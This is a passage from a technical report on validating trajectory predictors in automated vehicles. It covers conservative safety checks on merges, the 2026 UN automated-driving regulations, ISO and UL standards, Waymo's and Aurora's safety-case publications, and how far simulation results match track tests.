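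If the checker allowed for such a cut-in at every moment, the ego vehicle could never overtake a slower car in the next lane, because it has to come within 70 metres to pass. The methods therefore exclude behaviour that breaks traffic rules from the reachable sets, including cutting in without leaving enough room. This lets the ego vehicle overtake, but the guarantee no longer covers the cut-in at 40 metres. After that cut-in, the ego vehicle has to brake to rebuild the gap. If the other car brakes hard in the meantime, they may collide, and the other driver would be considered at fault.

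The guarantee also requires that:

- perception detects every relevant road user, and the sets include the error in each measured position and speed;
- the limits on braking and acceleration are right for the vehicles and the road surface;
- the ego vehicle can really carry out the fallback;
- the computer finishes each check in time.

A bus whose front section has disappeared from view, as in one of the Cruise recalls, would break the first condition.

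The merge shows how cautious such a check can make the car. In the careful version described earlier, the ego vehicle pulls out at 25 metres per second, 40 metres ahead of a van travelling at 30, and the van's driver barely has to slow down. Suppose the check requires that the van could stop in time even if the ego vehicle braked fully at 8 m/s². With a one-second reaction time and braking of 6 m/s², the van would have to be 66 metres behind. Even if it could brake at 8 m/s², it would have to be 47 metres behind, so the check rejects the merge either way. If the van brakes at 6 m/s², the total gap must be about 74 metres, or two and a half seconds, to include the ego vehicle's own length and the space it needs behind the vehicle in front. In busy traffic, the car may reach the end of the slip road before it finds a gap that long.

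Developers can reduce this caution by assuming that other vehicles brake less hard, but this weakens the guarantee. If the check works, bad forecasts show up more often as emergency fallbacks and missed gaps than as collisions, so the closed-loop test should count how often the check overrides the planner.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task, at least under certain conditions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the regulations consist of two texts with essentially the same technical requirements, each under a different international agreement. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply it are bound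 by it and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides separately whether to put it into law.

News reports gave conflicting dates for when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force roughly one month away, but the official notification by the United Nations (2026) sets a later date for Regulation No. 185. The regulation takes effect on about 30 January 2027, six months after the notification, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object by then. The agreement has 62 parties, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), so 13 objections would stop the regulation. More than half of the parties took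 part in the June vote, which was unanimous.

| Text | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | 24 June 2026 | Established, but binding only where a country puts it into law |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | About 30 January 2027 | In force for the countries that apply it |
| Guidance document for both | March 2027 at the earliest | Explains the requirements and adds none |
| China's standard GB 44721 | 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types, 1 July 2028 for all | Mandatory in China |

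The date in the first row comes from the session minutes in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The guidance date comes from the same site's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), and the site also gives the Chinese dates. The United States voted for the global text, but the law firm Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy it into American law (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing, and is taking comments until July 2027.

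#### What a manufacturer has to show

The general standard, in section 3.1 of the global text, is that the system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". It must also be free from unreasonable risk. A manufacturer has to support this in five ways:

- It runs a safety management system, meaning a set of audited company processes that cover development, production and use on the road.
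- It submits a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence.
- It shows that its test environments, including simulators, are credible.
- It validates the system by a combination of simulation, track tests and road tests.
- It monitors the cars in service and reports serious events to the authorities.

According to the March 2026 minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on company processes, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. To comply, a manufacturer therefore has to explain why the merges it tested, with the pass marks it used, support the claim that the car is safe, rather than just list the merges the car passed.

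Neither text sets a requirement for a trajectory predictor on its own. The driving requirements apply to the complete system. For example, it must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and its driving "shall not cause a collision". Sidley notes that the January draft contained no quantitative performance requirements and mandated no specific technology. A car could gain approval without a separate predictor. If it has one, neither text limits displacement error, late forecasts or simulated collision rate. The predictor is relevant to approval only if the manufacturer's argument in the safety case depends on it.

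An older UN rule shows what a numerical requirement would look like. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision at that moment exceeds

$$\frac{\Delta v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At a closing speed of 11 metres per second, this gives 1.27 seconds, or a gap of 14 metres. The car has to be braking at 6 m/s² no later than 0.35 seconds after the cut-in, which is 1.07 seconds after the movement became visible. If perception, planning and brakes use 0.6 seconds, a little under half a second remains for the predictor to recognise the cut-in. A rule for the whole car can thus imply a limit for one component, although the limit changes if the brakes or the perception get faster.

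The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, wants more such numbers. It supported adoption of the global text but objected that the human-driver standard "lacks objective measurement criteria". It also called the ban on causing collisions unachievable, because sensors can be blocked and other road users are unpredictable. The first objection is fair, because two manufacturers could choose quite different ideas of a careful driver and both claim to meet the standard. Under a proposed amendment to the guidance, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they determine and apply the concept, so the assessor could at least see the difference. The second is weaker than it looks, because a car can be in a collision without causing it, for example when another driver cuts in too closely.

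#### What makes a simulator credible

Simulation credibility, covered in section 5.2.1 of the global text, is the evidence that a simulator's results are reliable enough for the decision they support. A June amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For a merging test, that should include whether the other traffic reacts, which sensor errors the simulator reproduces, and how hard the simulated car can brake and steer before the vehicle model becomes inaccurate. A developer who used log replay would have to explain why the results are relevant to a merge in which the van should have slowed down.

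The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls these provisions extremely prescriptive, because some cover the qualifications of the people who run the tools, and objects that they give no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The two complaints are compatible, because the text regulates the process in detail but doesn't specify how closely a simulated gap must match a real one.

Authorities can check a manufacturer's claims with confirmatory tests. Under the European Commission's proposed guidance (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs), the assessor may choose scenarios from the system's description, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case, and may run them in simulation if the toolchain can handle them. An assessor who uses the manufacturer's own simulator could confirm that the car passes there, but any error in the simulated traffic would affect the confirmatory test too.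 A track test avoids that problem, and the June amendments clarify that the detailed track-testing paragraphs apply when an assessor conducts or requires such a test.

Another proposal for the guidance, from the standards body SAE, would require a manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision in its road tests or in confirmatory tests. If the system played a part, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause (GlobalAutoRegs). A wrong forecast could be the cause, so an authority might then look at the predictor directly.

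#### Monitoring after approval

Manufacturers must keep monitoring the cars and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences. The cars must also store safety-related data, and a June amendment requires this data to include visual images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Engineers could use such a record to reconstruct a cut-in and rerun the predictor on it.

Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so the European Commission has studied indicators that might. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the Commission's test on SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with 0.832. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen crash scores as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving,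 so 0.5 is chance. These indicators are useful for a fleet's average, but they would be poor alarms for single events because normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms would be false.

The rules are still changing. The working group's second phase is due to deliver amendments by January 2029, and its planned work includes more on credibility and on testing the suitability of a safety case. The United Kingdom has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 lack matching provisions for assessing them. Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because engineers have trouble tracing the cause of an accident in a single network. British officials have discussed approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lights, but that approval would apply to the complete driving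 system and not to its predictor.

### What ISO and UL standards add

The UN texts state what a manufacturer must demonstrate. Industry standards describe in more detail how to demonstrate it, and most are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

| Standard | What it adds for a predictor |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazards from faults, such as a computer that crashes and stops sending forecasts |
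| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements, data and assurance arguments for AI components in road vehicles |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design, verification and validation of the complete automated driving system |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | What a safety case for an autonomous product should cover |

The difference between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 matters most here. If a predictor forecasts that a car will stay in its lane and the car cuts in, the error would not count as a fault under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, because nothing has broken. It would fall under ISO 21448 as an insufficiency triggered by certain conditions. That standard requires developers to look for those conditions, reduce the number of known dangerous scenarios, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is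 acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to a standard for predictors. It applies the approach of the two older standards to AI, so a developer would derive safety requirements for the predictor from those of the vehicle, much as in the cut-in calculation. It also covers the training data and what happens after deployment. It does not specify the tolerable delay, and no general standard could, because that depends on the planner, the brakes and the road.

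UL 4600 is meant to help find omissions in a safety case. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the developer must consider or explain why they don't apply, and it calls for an independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a particular technology or set a pass mark for driving performance. It also calls for developers to attach measurable indicators to their claims, so that field data can show when a claim was wrong. If the safety case assumes that the predictor is late in one in 10,000 sharp cut-ins, the fleet should record how often it is late in these cut-ins.

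Regulators may come to rely on such processes for AI more generally. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that would cover data, model development, testing and changes, in line with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the general AI standard ISO/IEC 42001. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would avoid the need for product-specific AI test procedures and a new approval for each model update. This would save much work for a company that retrains its predictor every few weeks. But the robotaxi recalls suggest that a good process can still produce a bad update, so the proposal makes sense only if the company reruns its closed-loop tests on every new version.

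### What Waymo and Aurora publish

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most companies. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, describes the criteria for approving a new software release and who makes the decision. The criteria concern the behaviour and risk of the complete system. The paper describes the method in general terms and doesn't give the limits a release must meet.

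*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one part of the method in more detail. In these tests, another road user starts a conflict, for example by cutting in. Waymo compares its system's collisions and serious injuries with those of a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. This model is a concrete version of a "competent and careful" driver, and a demanding one, since real drivers look away. It is also a good way to set the threshold $c$ from the acceptance formula, because it adjusts to the difficulty of each scenario, so a system doesn't have to avoid a crash that the model driver couldn't avoid.

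Waymo applied the same benchmark to reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) report that the model driver would have prevented 62.5% of them and Waymo's system 75%. The difference is uncertain because there were few crashes. All of these tests were simulated, so they support the first and fifth claims in the chain only if the second holds.

Aurora, which began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025, has published the structure of its safety case. Its five top-level claims are that the truck is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. More detailed claims and their evidence support each one. Before the launch, Aurora reported an "Autonomy Readiness Measure", a weighted share of the claims for which it had finished the work. This helped track the company's progress but doesn't measure risk,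 because a truck with 99% of its claims complete could still lack the evidence on cut-ins.

None of these publications gives a pass mark for the predictor, such as how late a forecast may be, how many simulated merges a new version must complete, or how much worse than its predecessor it may be in one type of scenario. The companies have understandable reasons for withholding these numbers, which would reveal something about their designs and mean little without the planner and scenarios they belong to. Waymo's predictor may not even have a separate threshold, since the same component also generates the car's own path. Outside readers have to judge the companies by their methods and road records, because only a regulator with access to the safety case could check the thresholds.

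### How well simulation matches the road

The second claim in the chain has the least public evidence. The most direct way to test it is to run the same scenario in simulation and with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a car that ran the open-source driving software Apollo. They simulated many versions of a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, selected some with safe outcomes and some with unsafe ones, and repeated those on a test track.

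Track tests confirmed 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3% of those that were safe. The simulator was thus useful for finding dangerous cases, although more than a third of the cases it flagged were safe on the track. False passes matter more for a safety case. About one simulated pass in fifteen failed on the track, which is far too many if the claim is that the car fails once in 10,000 cut-ins. The team ran few track tests, with one car in low-speed scenes, so the percentages don't carry over to motorway merges, but they suggest how high a rate of false passes a developer would have to rule out.

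A developer can use such pairs to set a safety margin. Suppose a car performs 20 merges on a track and again in simulation, and the smallest gap to the van averages 0.5 metres larger in simulation, with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres for the difference. To be 95% sure that the real gap is large enough, the developer would have to require a simulated gap about 1.8 metres larger than the one required on the road, and somewhat more because 20 pairs are few. If a predictor passes in simulation by less than this margin, the result is not enough to show that it would pass in a real car.

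Paired runs can also make road tests go further. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation*, use simulated results to correct the average of a small number of real ones. If a batch of real merges happened to be easy ones, the simulator will show this, because the car will also have done unusually well in their simulated copies. When the simulated average is known precisely, the variance of the corrected estimate is

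$$\text{Var}_{\text{corrected}} = (1 - \rho^2)\,\text{Var}_{\text{real only}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real results for the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.9, 19 real merges are worth as much as 100 without simulation. With 0.5, it takes 75. The formula gives "credible" a practical meaning, since it shows how much road testing a simulator can replace. It works best for quantities that vary in every run, such as the smallest gap or the hardest braking. For crashes, the developer would need enough real ones to estimate the correlation, and no responsible test programme will have them.

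Track tests can't show how ordinary drivers respond to a merging car. The other driver on a proving ground is usually a professional who knows that the car is about to merge. Developers can use that driver's braking to confirm that the simulator computes distances and speeds correctly, but it is weak evidence of how a tired commuter who has not noticed the slip road would react. For that, they need recordings of the car merging among ordinary drivers on public motorways.
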